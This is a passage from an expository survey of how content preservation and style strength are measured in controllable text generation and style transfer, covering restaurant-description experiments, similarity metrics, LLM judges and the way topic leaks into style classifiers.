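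### What the restaurant experiments found

Oraby and colleagues compared three versions of one network. The first received only the facts, the second also received one token naming the personality, and the third received the 36 parameters. The error figures in this table are averages over the five styles and exclude hallucinations, which the study did not count.

| Measure | No style input | One style token | 36 parameters |
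|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions per output | .01 | .48 | .06 |
| Repeats per output | .00 | .39 | .03 |
| Substitutions per output | .10 | .32 | .02 |
| Entropy (training texts: 9.34) | 7.87 | 8.47 | 8.58 |
| Marker correlation, agreeable | .05 | .35 | .28 |
| Marker correlation, conscientious | .59 | .66 | .67 |
| Marker correlation, disagreeable | −.07 | .31 | .40 |
| Marker correlation, extravert | −.06 | .57 | .76 |
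| Marker correlation, unconscientious | −.11 | .53 | .63 |

The model without style input made about one error in every nine outputs, but it lost much of the variation. It wasn't given the requested style, so its correlation of .59 for the conscientious style can't be a sign of control. Its default style apparently happened to resemble that one. Its correlation for how facts were joined in the agreeable style was .78, higher than that of the model with the token. Correlations should therefore be compared with those of a model that was never given the style request.

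The token produced the styles but made the output much less accurate, with 1.20 errors per output. The test lists average about seven facts, so the slot error rate was roughly .17. The disagreeable style had the most errors, at 1.90 per output. The third model was as accurate as the first, with a slot error rate of .11, and had the highest marker correlation in four of the five styles.

The 2019 results are evidence against the idea that a vague style request causes content errors and a detailed one prevents them. Harrison and colleagues changed the network's attention mechanism and training settings and dropped a step that reranked the outputs by their content. Given only the personality label, their models had slot error rates between .000 and .009, so the label had evidently not caused the earlier errors.

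Their gains in style came from the 36 parameters. With the label alone, marker correlation averaged .50 or .51, against .48 for the 2018 model with the token. With all 36, it averaged .93 or .94, up from .55, and entropy rose to between 8.74 and 8.80. The slot error rate depended on where the style settings entered the network. It was .004 when they were extra items in the list of facts, .014 when they went to the decoder, and .103, or about one fact in ten, when they were attached to every fact. Marker correlation was equally good in all three cases.

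A score of .94 also shows only that the model used the markers it was given, which is useful control over the output but a more modest result than it seems. The 36 settings record which constructions PERSONAGE used in the reference text, so the model in effect receives a list of the markers in the reference.

Harrison and colleagues also tested control over contrast, the use of "but". Their best model on this measure made a valid contrast in 81% of its attempts, against 75% for an earlier system. The abstract reports that content errors fell from 16% to 2%, but in the results table the 2% is for descriptions without contrast, and the rate for contrastive ones is nearly 6%. One printed output makes a proper contrast, that a place called Clowns "has a high customer rating but is not child friendly", but omits that Clowns costs more than $30.

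### What the scores leave out

Entropy rises with any variation, including variation that wasn't requested. A model that ignored the requested style and picked one of the five personalities at random would have high entropy, and so would one that made up a new fact for every restaurant. The target of 9.34 is also doubtful because it comes from a training set many times larger than the set of outputs. Larger sets contain more rare phrases, so some gap would remain even for a perfect model. The entropy of the 1,390 reference texts would be a fairer target.

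Marker correlation doesn't measure how often the markers appear overall. Suppose the extravert references contain "you know" 1.0 times on average, "basically" 0.4 times and "damn" never. A model with averages of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 scores a perfect 1, though it uses the markers only half as often. Comparing the average counts would show the difference.

A model can reproduce the markers of a style without giving readers the impression those markers are meant to create. Oraby and colleagues showed crowdworkers 150 outputs of their 36-parameter model. Five workers read each output and filled in a short personality questionnaire about the speaker, and the output passed if at least three of them rated the intended trait above its opposite. In the conscientious style, 97% of the outputs passed. In the unconscientious style only 17% did, or about 5 of 30, although the two marker correlations were almost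 equal at .67 and .63. Seven of the ten unconscientious reference texts passed, so people could recognise the style, though not easily. Perhaps a speaker who says "I don't know" and then recites every fact about the restaurant did not seem unconscientious to the raters.

The human ratings in the 2019 study don't show whether the higher correlation fixed this. Harrison and colleagues asked people to rate how fluent and how interesting the outputs were, on scales from 1 to 5, but not to identify which personality they conveyed. The five styles scored between 3.39 and 3.51 for interest, against 3.07 for plain descriptions. Readers noticed a difference from plain text, but a model could produce that difference while conveying the wrong personality.

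Slot error rate can also mislead because it ignores changes in certainty, as the output about The Eagle shows. The slot check accepts "kind of in riverside" and "kind of near Burger King" because the right values are there, but "kind of" weakens both facts. A coffee shop is either in the riverside area or not. If weakened facts count as errors, the rate for that output rises from .125 to .375. Whether they should count depends on the tester's note of what must not change. If the note says that hedges must not change, the tester needs a separate count of facts whose certainty changed, because the standard formula doesn't include them.

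The formula is also much less useful when the scripts can't find all four kinds of error. In *Curate and Generate*, Oraby, Harrison and colleagues (2019) built a corpus of 300,000 sentences from real restaurant reviews. The vocabulary was too large for a script to recognise substitutions and additions, so they counted only deletions and repeats. One of their models had to mention a gyro salad and its meat in a long, positive sentence. It wrote that the meat was "so tender and juicy that it melted in your mouth". Both items appear once, so the error rate is zero, but the input contained nothing about the meat's texture. The request for length, nominally a matter of style, had led the model to invent content.

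Even that lenient error count rose as the models had to control more aspects of style. The error rate was .063 for a model that controlled adjectives, .064 for one that also controlled sentiment, and .090 for one that controlled length, first person and exclamation marks as well. The simplest model's rate was .053, but that isn't comparable because its input contained no adjectives to get wrong. Word matching also couldn't show whether the sentiment was right, so human raters judged that.

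### Styles and contents the model has not seen together

The standard restaurant test uses new lists of facts with the same five styles the model saw in training. To test blended personalities, Oraby and colleagues gave the token model two labels at once. They excluded direct opposites, such as agreeable with disagreeable, which left eight pairs.

One output for the combination of disagreeable and extravert begins "Damn moderately priced Browns Cambridge is it's a pub". It repeats the price and omits that the pub is family-friendly. With two errors and seven facts in the list, the slot error rate is 2/7, or .29.

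The overall error figures are harder to interpret. Oraby and colleagues tried both orders of the labels, so each pair of personalities has 556 outputs, but they report dividing the errors by the 278 lists. They still interpret the results as errors per output. On that reading, deletions were more frequent than the average for the two separate personalities in seven of the eight pairs, and reached 1.20 per output for disagreeable plus extravert. Another kind of error was less frequent than that average in all eight. They call these errors "hallucinations", but their figures for single personalities match those reported as substitutions in the other 2018 study. If they did divide by 278, the figures for pairs are twice what they should be, and blending did not raise total errors above the average for the separate personalities in any pair.

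The evidence on style is ambiguous as well. One might expect a blend of two personalities to fall between them. The conscientious and disagreeable blend used more full stops and expletives than the conscientious style alone, and fewer than the disagreeable one. The disagreeable and extravert blend used more full stops than either of its component styles, and its marker correlation was .12 with the disagreeable style and −.03 with the extravert one. Oraby and colleagues take this as a sign of a novel voice, but a model that failed to control style would produce the same numbers. Someone could have made a target for comparison by averaging the two personalities' parameters in PERSONAGE and generating reference texts from the result.

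One sample from this experiment, a description of Browns Cambridge in a conscientious and disagreeable style, appears in both 2018 papers with a different fact in each. In the paper on blends it ends "It is in city centre", as the list requires. In the other paper it ends "It is in riverside", although the neighbouring samples for the same pub put it in the city centre. That counts as a substitution, which scores 1/7, or .14. Either the model changed the fact or someone copied it wrongly. The error is easy to miss because the sample is there to illustrate the blending of styles, and the discussion around it is about sentence length and swearing.

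Another way to test generalisation is to keep the style and change the subject. In *Controlling Personality Style in Dialogue with Zero-Shot Prompt-Based Learning*, Ramirez, Alsalihy and colleagues (2023) gave a language model examples of each personality describing restaurants, then asked it to describe video games. In one of the best settings, a classifier found the intended personality in about 97% of the outputs, and 86% of the facts were correct. But the classifier had learned the personalities from restaurant sentences, so it may have been recognising little more than words and phrases such as "damn" and "you know".

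### When the checker is the problem

Ramirez and colleagues also ran the restaurant test. They used Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters, and put ten examples of each style in the prompt. The model wrote several candidates for each list, and they chose the best with a formula that combined facts, style and fluency. The classifier found the right personality in all the chosen outputs, but the slot error rate was about .22, and only 39% of the outputs had both the right personality and the right facts. Earlier networks trained specifically for the task got about 99% of the facts right.

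Some of that gap may be due to the checking script. When Ramirez and colleagues added word overlap with the input to the selection formula, the measured accuracy on facts rose from 76.6% to 78.5%. They suspect that the script finds a fact more easily when the output uses the wording of the input. If so, the script penalises any style that departs from that wording. As a model gets better at an unusual style, the script will count more of its correct facts as deletions, and the tester will report a conflict between style and content that is only an error in the script.

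Dušek and Kasner's *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) tested the keyword-matching script that Harrison and colleagues had used. On 400 outputs from a neural generator, the script agreed with experts every time on whether the output contained an error. On 200 descriptions written by people, it caught only 55% of the faulty ones, and a fifth of those it flagged had no error. Its designers had not built it to detect hallucinations, so the low error rates from 2019 are weak evidence that those models invented nothing. Another script, based on hand-written patterns, caught all the faulty descriptions written by people but also flagged correct ones, including "Cheap Chinese food for all the family", probably because nobody had listed "for all the family" as a way of saying family-friendly.

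Dušek and Kasner propose a three-step check that compares meaning instead of words. It uses a model trained for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Turn each fact into a plain sentence with a template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. Ask whether each of these sentences follows from the generated text. Any that doesn't is an omission.
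3. Join the fact sentences together and ask whether the generated text follows from them. If it doesn't, the text contains a hallucination.

In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The entailment model gives a probability of .97 that the location follows from the output, but only .04 that Blue Spice being a pub does, so the output has left out that fact. It gives a probability of .11 that the output follows from the facts, because they don't mention children.

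The method agreed with the experts on 97.8% of the generator's outputs, without any restaurant-specific training. In a sample of 100 cases where it disagreed with the pattern script, the method was right in 45 and the script in 34. On the human descriptions, its accuracy was only 70%, below both scripts. Many of these errors came from the value "restaurant". When that slot was ignored, the method caught 97.6% of the faulty descriptions, and its overall accuracy was 76.5%.

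The third step is the least reliable one for styled text. "Oh god, I don't know" doesn't follow from any list of facts about a coffee shop, so the check may flag it as a hallucination even when the model was asked for that style. Dušek and Kasner's version already flagged "adult only" as a rendering of "not family-friendly". A sensible modification is to have a language model list the factual claims in the output, without the chatter, and check each claim separately. The list should keep any hedges attached to the claims, or the check will miss weakened facts, as the slot count does.

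A language model can also do the whole check by marking passages that don't fit the data. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, tested this on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and on two tasks unrelated to structured data. They reviewed 216 of the models' marks by hand and found 49.5% fully correct, or 56.4% for models that reason before answering. Of 108 marks by paid crowdworkers, 45.3% were correct. The reviewers sampled equally from common and rare error types, so these percentages don't show how often a typical mark is right. The models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026. Some of the tested models' mistakes would matter in any fact check, such as marking an error because wind speeds were supposedly missing from data that contained them.

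The method's main limitation is that an omission leaves no passage to mark, and a better model would not change that. Kasner and colleagues recommend other methods for omissions and for overall style. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses a language model as a judge with categories for incorrect, uncheckable and misleading statements, but its rules exclude omissions. Under those rules, an output that stated one fact about The Eagle and dropped the other seven would have no errors. The "misleading" category could catch a hedge that distorts a fact, which slot counting can't. But it also covers superfluous remarks about the data source, and a judge might well apply it to "Let's see what we can find on The Eagle", which is how the agreeable style begins.

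Slot accuracy, the share of input values that appear in the output, detects omissions, but a text can score 100% and still contain any number of additions. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, still use it alongside other measures. A test therefore needs one check that looks for each input fact in the text and another that checks whether the input facts support each claim in the text.

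Low scores in recent work should be read with the same caution. In *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026), six models wrote replies in an empathetic and a formal tone. Scores for coverage of the expected entities and for separation between the two tones were low, and neither rose steadily with model size. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the models without checking the scorer on correct texts in each tone.

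PersonageNLG makes it easy to test whether a fact checker is reacting to style. The 1,390 reference texts should express their facts correctly, so a tester can run the checker on them first and compare how many errors it flags in each style. If it flags far more in unconscientious references than in conscientious ones, it is probably reacting to the style. Someone still has to review the flagged errors, because some may be real. Ramirez and colleagues print examples from the corpus for an English pub that is listed as not family-friendly and has no listed rating. The conscientious description gives it "a mediocre rating", and the extravert one calls it "kid friendly".

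## Checking content when only a source text is available

Most texts that people want rewritten come without a list of facts. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email has only the email, so a tester must judge content preservation by comparing the rewrite x′ with the source x. The tester can't compute slot error rate because there are no slots. Researchers have mostly borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarisation, where they are usually used to compare an output with a correct answer that somebody wrote in advance.

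### How the metrics compare two texts

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, start from the sentence "I don't appreciate your lack of effort" and give two attempts at making it more polite:

- A: "I would like to express my concern regarding the effort being put forth"
- B: "I would appreciate less effort in the area"

Human raters found both rewrites more polite than the original. But B asks the person to do less work, and the raters marked it down heavily for content.

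The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU takes the share of the rewrite's single words that also occur in the source, p₁, and does the same for pairs, triples and runs of four words, which gives p₂, p₃ and p₄. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for rewrites shorter than the source. Attempt A shares 2 of its 13 words with the source ("I" and "effort"), so p₁ is 15%. Attempt B shares 3 of its 8 ("I", "appreciate" and "effort"), or 38%. Neither shares a pair of neighbouring words, so the full formula gives 0 for both unless the software smooths the zeros away. On single words, the wrong rewrite wins easily.

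METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of the same word, and it gives more weight to how much of the source appears in the rewrite than to how much of the rewrite appears in the source. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. On exact words, B again scores higher, three to two.

Other metrics compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that words or texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest computes one embedding u for the source and one, v, for the rewrite, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). BERTScore works word by word. It computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs every word with its closest match in the other text, and averages:

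R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)  P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)  F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here m and n are the numbers of words in the source and the rewrite. Word Mover's Distance instead finds the smallest total distance needed to move all the words of one text onto the words of the other, so a low value means the texts are close. BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings, outputs a score directly.

QuestEval generates questions from the texts and compares the answers found in each. Pauli and colleagues showed their raters a casual sentence about wanting to binge-watch Netflix all weekend, along with a more formal version that replaced Netflix with Hulu. The question "What does the writer want to watch?" has a different answer in each version. In their steering experiments, Tran and colleagues checked whether each text entailed the other.

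The last approach is to ask a language model. Pauli and colleagues give the model the source, the rewrite and the requested style, tell it that content unrelated to that style should stay, and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. None of the other metrics described so far takes the requested style change as input.

### Why similarity is the wrong measure

Similarity between a rewrite and its source falls whether the style changed, as requested, or the content changed by mistake, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a faithful rewrite makes a ten-word sentence formal by replacing four words, while an unfaithful one replaces only "Netflix" with "Hulu". The faithful rewrite has 60% word overlap with the source, and the unfaithful one has 90%. A model therefore scores lower the better it is at restyling, and only a copy of the source gets a perfect score.

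Comparing embeddings reduces the penalty for synonyms, but it can still miss changes in meaning. "Netflix" and "Hulu" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings tend to be close. "Less effort" and "lack of effort" are also fairly close.

Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020), in *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, collected human ratings for 14,000 pairs of sentences. At least three people rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 1 to 5. Pairs of formal and informal versions of a sentence scored highest, at 3.83. Restaurant reviews that people had rewritten with the opposite sentiment scored 2.68, the lowest of the genuine rewrites and not far above the 2.14 for random pairs of reviews. BERTScore was 0.92 for both kinds of rewrite, so it did not distinguish reversing a review's sentiment from changing a sentence's formality.

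Whether that is a fault depends on how style is defined. The raters judged meaning as a whole, with no instruction to ignore sentiment. Under the data-driven definition, a reversed opinion isn't a content error, so a high score would be correct. But BERTScore would be correct only by coincidence, because it has no information about which difference was intended.

The same study makes it easier to read the raw numbers. Unrelated sentences drawn at random from the same collections had an average BERTScore of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for real rewrites and paraphrases. A score of 0.84 sounds like a text that is mostly intact, and here it means two sentences with nothing to do with each other. One way to correct for this is to subtract the floor b, the average for random pairs, and stretch what is left:

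s* = (s − b) / (1 − b)

For the formality rewrites, s is 0.92 and b is 0.83, so s* is 0.53. The floor depends on the texts and on the network behind the metric, so testers have to compute their own. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) is a good example. It reports the cosine similarity of 91,953 rewritten abstracts to their originals alongside the average for random pairs of abstracts (0.109), and adds a human check of a sample.

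Yamshchikov and colleagues propose that a metric must at least rank random sentence pairs below real rewrites. Cosine similarity between averaged word embeddings failed this test, because it scored random pairs of Bible verses as more similar than paraphrases from another collection. They recommend Word Mover's Distance as the most reasonable choice, though they found that no metric came close enough to human judgement. Passing the test is weak evidence that content is preserved, because a metric can rank rewrites above random pairs and still give a high score to a rewrite that changes Netflix to Hulu.

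Comparing the output with a rewrite by a person, instead of with the source, looks like a way out, because the person's version is already in the right style. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a study of removing toxic language in nine languages, combines the two comparisons in a weighted sum:

c = w₁ cos(source, output) + w₂ cos(output, reference)

Comparing outputs with references requires a reference for every test sentence, which many testers don't have. There are also many good ways to make a sentence polite, so a good output may resemble none of the references. In the first version of Pauli and colleagues' paper, BERTScore correlated with human ratings of formality rewrites at 0.80 when it compared the output with the source, but at only 0.51 when it compared the output with a reference.

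### Masking the style words

*Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a four-step procedure that hides the words that carry the style before measuring similarity.

1. Train a simple classifier, a logistic regression on individual words, to predict the style label of each text.
2. Put the words with the largest weights, positive or negative, into a style lexicon. For restaurant reviews it included "horrible", "ruined", "mouthwatering" and "refreshing".
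3. Replace every lexicon word in the source and in the rewrite with the same placeholder.
4. Compute the similarity of the masked texts.

In one example, a system turned "the girls up front incompetent" into "the girls up front are amazing". Four of the output's six words occur in the source, an overlap of 67%. Masking both "incompetent" and "amazing" raises the overlap to 83%, since five of six words then match. The remaining mismatch is "are", which corrects the source's grammar.

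Masking also helped human raters agree on content. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.173 on the original texts and 0.297 on masked texts. That is still low, but the raters no longer had to decide for themselves which words to ignore. Mir and colleagues recommend Word Mover's Distance on masked text as the automatic metric. *GTAE* (2021) adopted it as the main content measure for a style-transfer system, and *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising* (2023) introduced masked versions of BLEU and embedding similarity.

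The method works only if separate words carry the style. That is roughly true of sentiment, the one task Mir and colleagues tried, but not of attempt A, where the politeness comes from rebuilding the whole sentence and no short list of words can be hidden to remove it.

Masking can also hide real errors. If a review says the soup was "mouthwatering" and the rewrite says it was "refreshing", both words become the same placeholder. The classifier also doesn't distinguish words that predict a label because of style from words that predict it because of content. If it were trained on the gothic novels and science fiction of Gero and colleagues, "vampire" would probably enter the lexicon, and a rewrite could then replace the vampire with a robot without penalty. Mir and colleagues kept their lexicon short to avoid masking content words, and accepted that it would miss some style words.

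### How the older tests hid the fault

By 2019, researchers had described the fault and proposed a remedy. Yet similarity metrics kept doing well in meta-evaluations, which compare a metric's scores with human judgements. Pauli and colleagues set out to explain why.

They began with existing data, including five collections of style-transfer outputs that people had already rated for content. The tasks were changing sentiment, changing formality, simplifying text, making inappropriate arguments acceptable, and translating between medical and lay language. For each metric, they computed the Spearman correlation between its scores and the human ratings, which is 1 if the two rank the outputs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

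Then they built a test set of 500 items, each with a source sentence and two rewrites. One rewrite changes the style strongly and keeps the content. The other changes the style less, stays close to the original wording, and deliberately replaces, omits or invents a key piece of information. People wrote 100 items, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other 400, which cover catchier headlines, politer emails, more persuasive requests and more formal sentences. Three people rated every item. Their agreement on content was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.768), and the average style rating was 4.27 out of 5, so most rewrites did change the style.

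| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, existing system outputs | Correlation with human ratings, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.60 | 0.78 |

These figures come from the later version of the paper. The first version used Pearson correlations, which showed nearly the same pattern, with 0.69 and 0.11 for BERTScore, 0.57 and −0.17 for BLEU, and 0.82 for Llama on the new test set.

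On the existing outputs, BERTScore beats a 70-billion-parameter model that is given the requested style, but it is almost useless on the new set. Pauli and colleagues suspect that in the older data, the outputs that kept the content also stayed close to the source's wording, because the systems were weak and lost the source's words when they lost its content.

Mir and colleagues' study, whose ratings are among the five collections, includes an example in which counting shared words ranks two outputs correctly. A reviewer "wouldn't recommend until management works on friendliness and communication with residents", and the systems had to make the sentence positive. One wrote "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management", which shares 3 of its 10 words with the source. Another wrote "until management works on friendliness and is a great place for communication with residents",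 which shares 9 of its 14. Neither is good, but the second clearly keeps more of what the reviewer was talking about.

Human rewrites have a different weakness as test data because they rarely contain serious content errors for a metric to detect. Llama was already ahead on these rewrites in the first version of the paper, at 0.59, compared with 0.45 for BERTScore and 0.33 for BLEU.

This matters more as generators improve, because a current language model can reword a whole paragraph and get one detail wrong. Such output is much closer to the new test set than to the garbled reviews of 2019. BERTScore's correlation of 0.68 on older outputs therefore doesn't justify trusting it on output from current models.

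### How far to trust the new test set

Pauli and colleagues designed the set to separate the metrics, but the design reverses the bias of the old data. Staying close to the source went with keeping the content in the old data, but in the new data it goes with an error by construction, so BLEU could hardly have done well. On the 50 sentiment items, BLEU's correlation in the first version was −0.82 and Llama's was 0.80, so a metric that preferred whichever rewrite looked less like the source would have matched the large model. The exact size of BLEU's failure mostly reflects how the items were paired. A fairer set would include heavy and light restyling, each with and without errors.

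This objection is weaker against Llama's result. Llama did respectably on the old data, where closeness to the source was a good sign, and well on the new data, where it was a bad sign. A simple preference for near or distant rewrites would not produce both results.

The 400 items written by GPT-4o-mini may also be easier to judge than the hand-written ones. The prompts told it to substitute some key information, omit some, or add a very short extra detail, so the errors are fairly blatant and confined to single sentences. One language model may also be good at spotting the kind of error that another makes on request. In the first version, Llama's correlations were 0.80 and 0.72 on the two hand-written tasks and between 0.84 and 0.90 on the four synthetic ones, which is consistent with the synthetic items being easier, though the gap is small.

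A big change of style may also remove some content. Pauli and colleagues accept this, and say only that such a loss should count for less than a content change unrelated to the style. In their own example, Attempt A omits whose effort is at issue, and expresses "concern" about the effort without stating that there is too little of it. This is probably intended in a polite email, but could be a serious omission in a written warning to an employee.

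*DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German, provides independent evidence because its data were not chosen to make BLEU perform badly. Where the simplification paraphrased the source, the correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.64 for a prompted language model, 0.31 for BERTScore and 0.24 for BLEU. Where it mainly split long sentences, which changes few words, the correlation was 0.80 for the language model and 0.68 for BERTScore. The language model's advantage over BERTScore was therefore larger where there was more rewording, as expected if Pauli and colleagues are right.

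### A score from word probabilities

Prompting a 70-billion-parameter model for every pair of texts is slow, and small models sometimes fail to answer in the required format. Pauli and colleagues therefore propose LogProb, which never asks the model for a rating. It gives a small language model the source x and an instruction t, then reads off how probable the model finds each word of the finished rewrite, given the words before it. (Strictly, these are tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.) The calculation uses three instructions: rewrite in the requested style, paraphrase, and repeat. For a rewrite of n tokens,

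C = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

where pᵢ(t) = p(x′ᵢ | x, x′₁, …, x′ᵢ₋₁, t).

A word can legitimately be in the rewrite because the style calls for it, because it rephrases the source, or because it was in the source already. If it is likely for any of these reasons, the maximum is high and the word costs almost nothing. If it is unlikely under all three instructions, the score assumes that the content has changed. Suppose someone asks for a politer version of "Send the report by Friday" and gets "Could you please send the report by Monday?" With made-up probabilities, three of the words might look like this:

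| Word | Style | Paraphrase | Repeat | Log of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | .50 | .05 | .001 | −0.69 |
| report | .90 | .80 | .99 | −0.01 |
| Monday | .001 | .002 | .0001 | −6.21 |

The average log-probability is −2.30. If the output repeated "Friday" instead of saying "Monday", and the model gave "Friday" a probability of .99, the average would be −0.24. BLEU would have penalized "please" and "Monday" alike.

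On the new test set, LogProb's correlation with the human ratings was 0.63 with an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.54 with a 3-billion model and 0.37 with a 1-billion model. (The first version of the paper gave 0.57 for the 8-billion model.) Prompting the same 8-billion model for a rating did slightly better, at 0.67, but took 0.37 seconds per item, against 0.07 for LogProb. The 1-billion model couldn't produce usable ratings when prompted. The case for using LogProb is therefore that it is faster and can be used with smaller models.

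The metric failed on sentiment, where the correlation was 0.12. With only 50 items, a correlation below about 0.28 can't be distinguished from zero. The maximum in the formula may be one reason for the failure. The sentiment items are news headlines, and if the instruction is to make a headline about a flood positive, words about a rescue or a rebuilt town become likely even though the source mentions neither. Invented news can then score well because it fits the requested style. A metric that takes the requested style into account needs some limit on what changes the style can justify, and people disagree about where to set that limit for sentiment.

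The formula has two other weaknesses. First, it adds up scores only for words in the rewrite, so it has no word to penalise when a fact is missing. If the rewrite were "Could you please send the report?", the only sign of the missing deadline would be the low probability the model gave to the sentence ending there. Second, because C is an average, each error affects it less in a longer text. The wrong "Monday" lowers the score by about 0.6 in a ten-word message and by 0.06 in a hundred-word one.

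### When only the certainty changes

If a rewrite changes "Netflix" to "Hulu", the error is easy to detect. Changes to hedges are harder to detect, and a rewriting model may add or remove hedges without being asked. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes rewrites that turned "30%" into "roughly 30%" despite instructions to preserve the meaning. Adding one word like this hardly changes a similarity score.

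Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether language models notice such changes. He took 80 passages and changed one expression of certainty, frequency or precision in each, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models had to decide whether the result preserved the meaning well enough to count as a change of style only, and the correct answer was always no. In the bare condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four judges, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites with an added instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

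| Judge | Bare edit approved | Approved within a rewrite | Approved with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

All four judges were worse at catching the altered sentence when the text around it was new, as it always is in style transfer. In one case DeepSeek approved a rewrite even though its explanation mentioned "a minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same text because of that shift.

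In 20 of 24 rewrites checked, the rewriting model seemed to have changed the meaning in some way beyond the planted error. Approving these texts was still a mistake, since the extra errors were further grounds for rejection. But they make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because some judges may have rejected a text for one of them and missed the planted error.

A bigger gap is that Kaliutau included no faithful rewrites. The acceptable candidates all differed from the source only in a heading. A judge that rejected every reworded passage would have had a perfect score in the last column but been useless for testing style transfer. The checklist should therefore be tested on rewrites known to be correct before it is adopted. The judges were also modest models by the standards of late 2026, so leading models may need the checklist less.

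The checklist is similar to the note a tester should write, before seeing any outputs, about what must not change. Pauli and colleagues' prompt names the requested style, which indicates what may vary, but it doesn't specify whether the difference between "often" and "always" counts as style.

### What researchers use now

Pauli and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using similarity metrics to evaluate style transfer, but practice in 2026 has been slow to change. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) measures content by ROUGE-L overlap with the source. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, and concludes from "reasonable semantic similarity" that the method's inputs are generally enough to preserve meaning. That conclusion doesn't follow, because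 a rewrite that stayed on topic but got a fact wrong would also have reasonable similarity. Tran and colleagues do better by using GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of outputs, in addition to computing automatic scores.

*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) shows that a text can score high on similarity to its source after losing nearly all of the source's facts. In its experiment, a language model reconstructed texts from which words had been deleted. Four annotators took three to five facts from each original, marked each fact as preserved, distorted or missing, and noted anything invented. Across all 54 reconstructions, BERTScore correlated fairly well with the share of surviving facts (Spearman 0.78). But when only a tenth of the text was kept before reconstruction, 3% of the facts survived and BERTScore was still about 0.84.

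The annotators' method also works for style transfer, where it reduces the problem to the easier one of checking a text against a list. The tester, or a language model that the tester supervises, lists the claims in the source, including any hedges, and crosses out whatever the requested style is allowed to change. Someone then checks that each remaining claim appears in the rewrite and that each claim in the rewrite appears in the source. For the complaint about effort, the list might be that the writer is unhappy, that the reason is too little effort, and that the effort is the reader's. Attempt B reverses the second claim. Attempt A keeps the first, hints at the second and drops the third, and the tester has to decide whether those changes are acceptable in a polite email.

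## Measuring style without measuring topic

A generator can keep every fact and still fail to change the style, so a test also has to measure style strength, which is how strongly an output shows the requested style. This was easy to measure with the restaurant data, because marker correlation only required counting markers from a known list. Nobody has such a list for a novelist or a colleague's emails. Testers instead train a program to recognize the style from examples, and those examples usually differ from other texts in subject as well.

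Anna and Ben, the made-up authors with identical styles, write mostly about different topics, Anna about football and Ben about tax. A classifier trained to tell them apart could learn to rely on topic, answering "Anna" whenever a text contains words such as "goal" and "referee".

| Test texts (invented example) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New texts with each author's usual mix of subjects | 80% |
| Both authors on football only | 50% |
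| Anna on tax, Ben on football | 0% |

The classifier recognises only football, but a tester who stopped at the first row would report that it recognises Anna's style. The mistake gets worse when the tester uses the classifier to grade a generator. The classifier would label a perfect imitation of Anna writing about tax as "Ben", and anybody's match report as "Anna". The generator could therefore raise its style score by changing the subject, which is the error that a content check is supposed to catch.

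### The instruments and how topic gets into them

An attribute classifier learns from labelled texts, such as formal and informal ones, and gives a new text a probability for each label. Style strength is then the share of outputs that get the requested label. The classifier will use anything that predicts the label in its training data. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much difference this makes. They used English translations of the Bible, which put the same passages in different styles, and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

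α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

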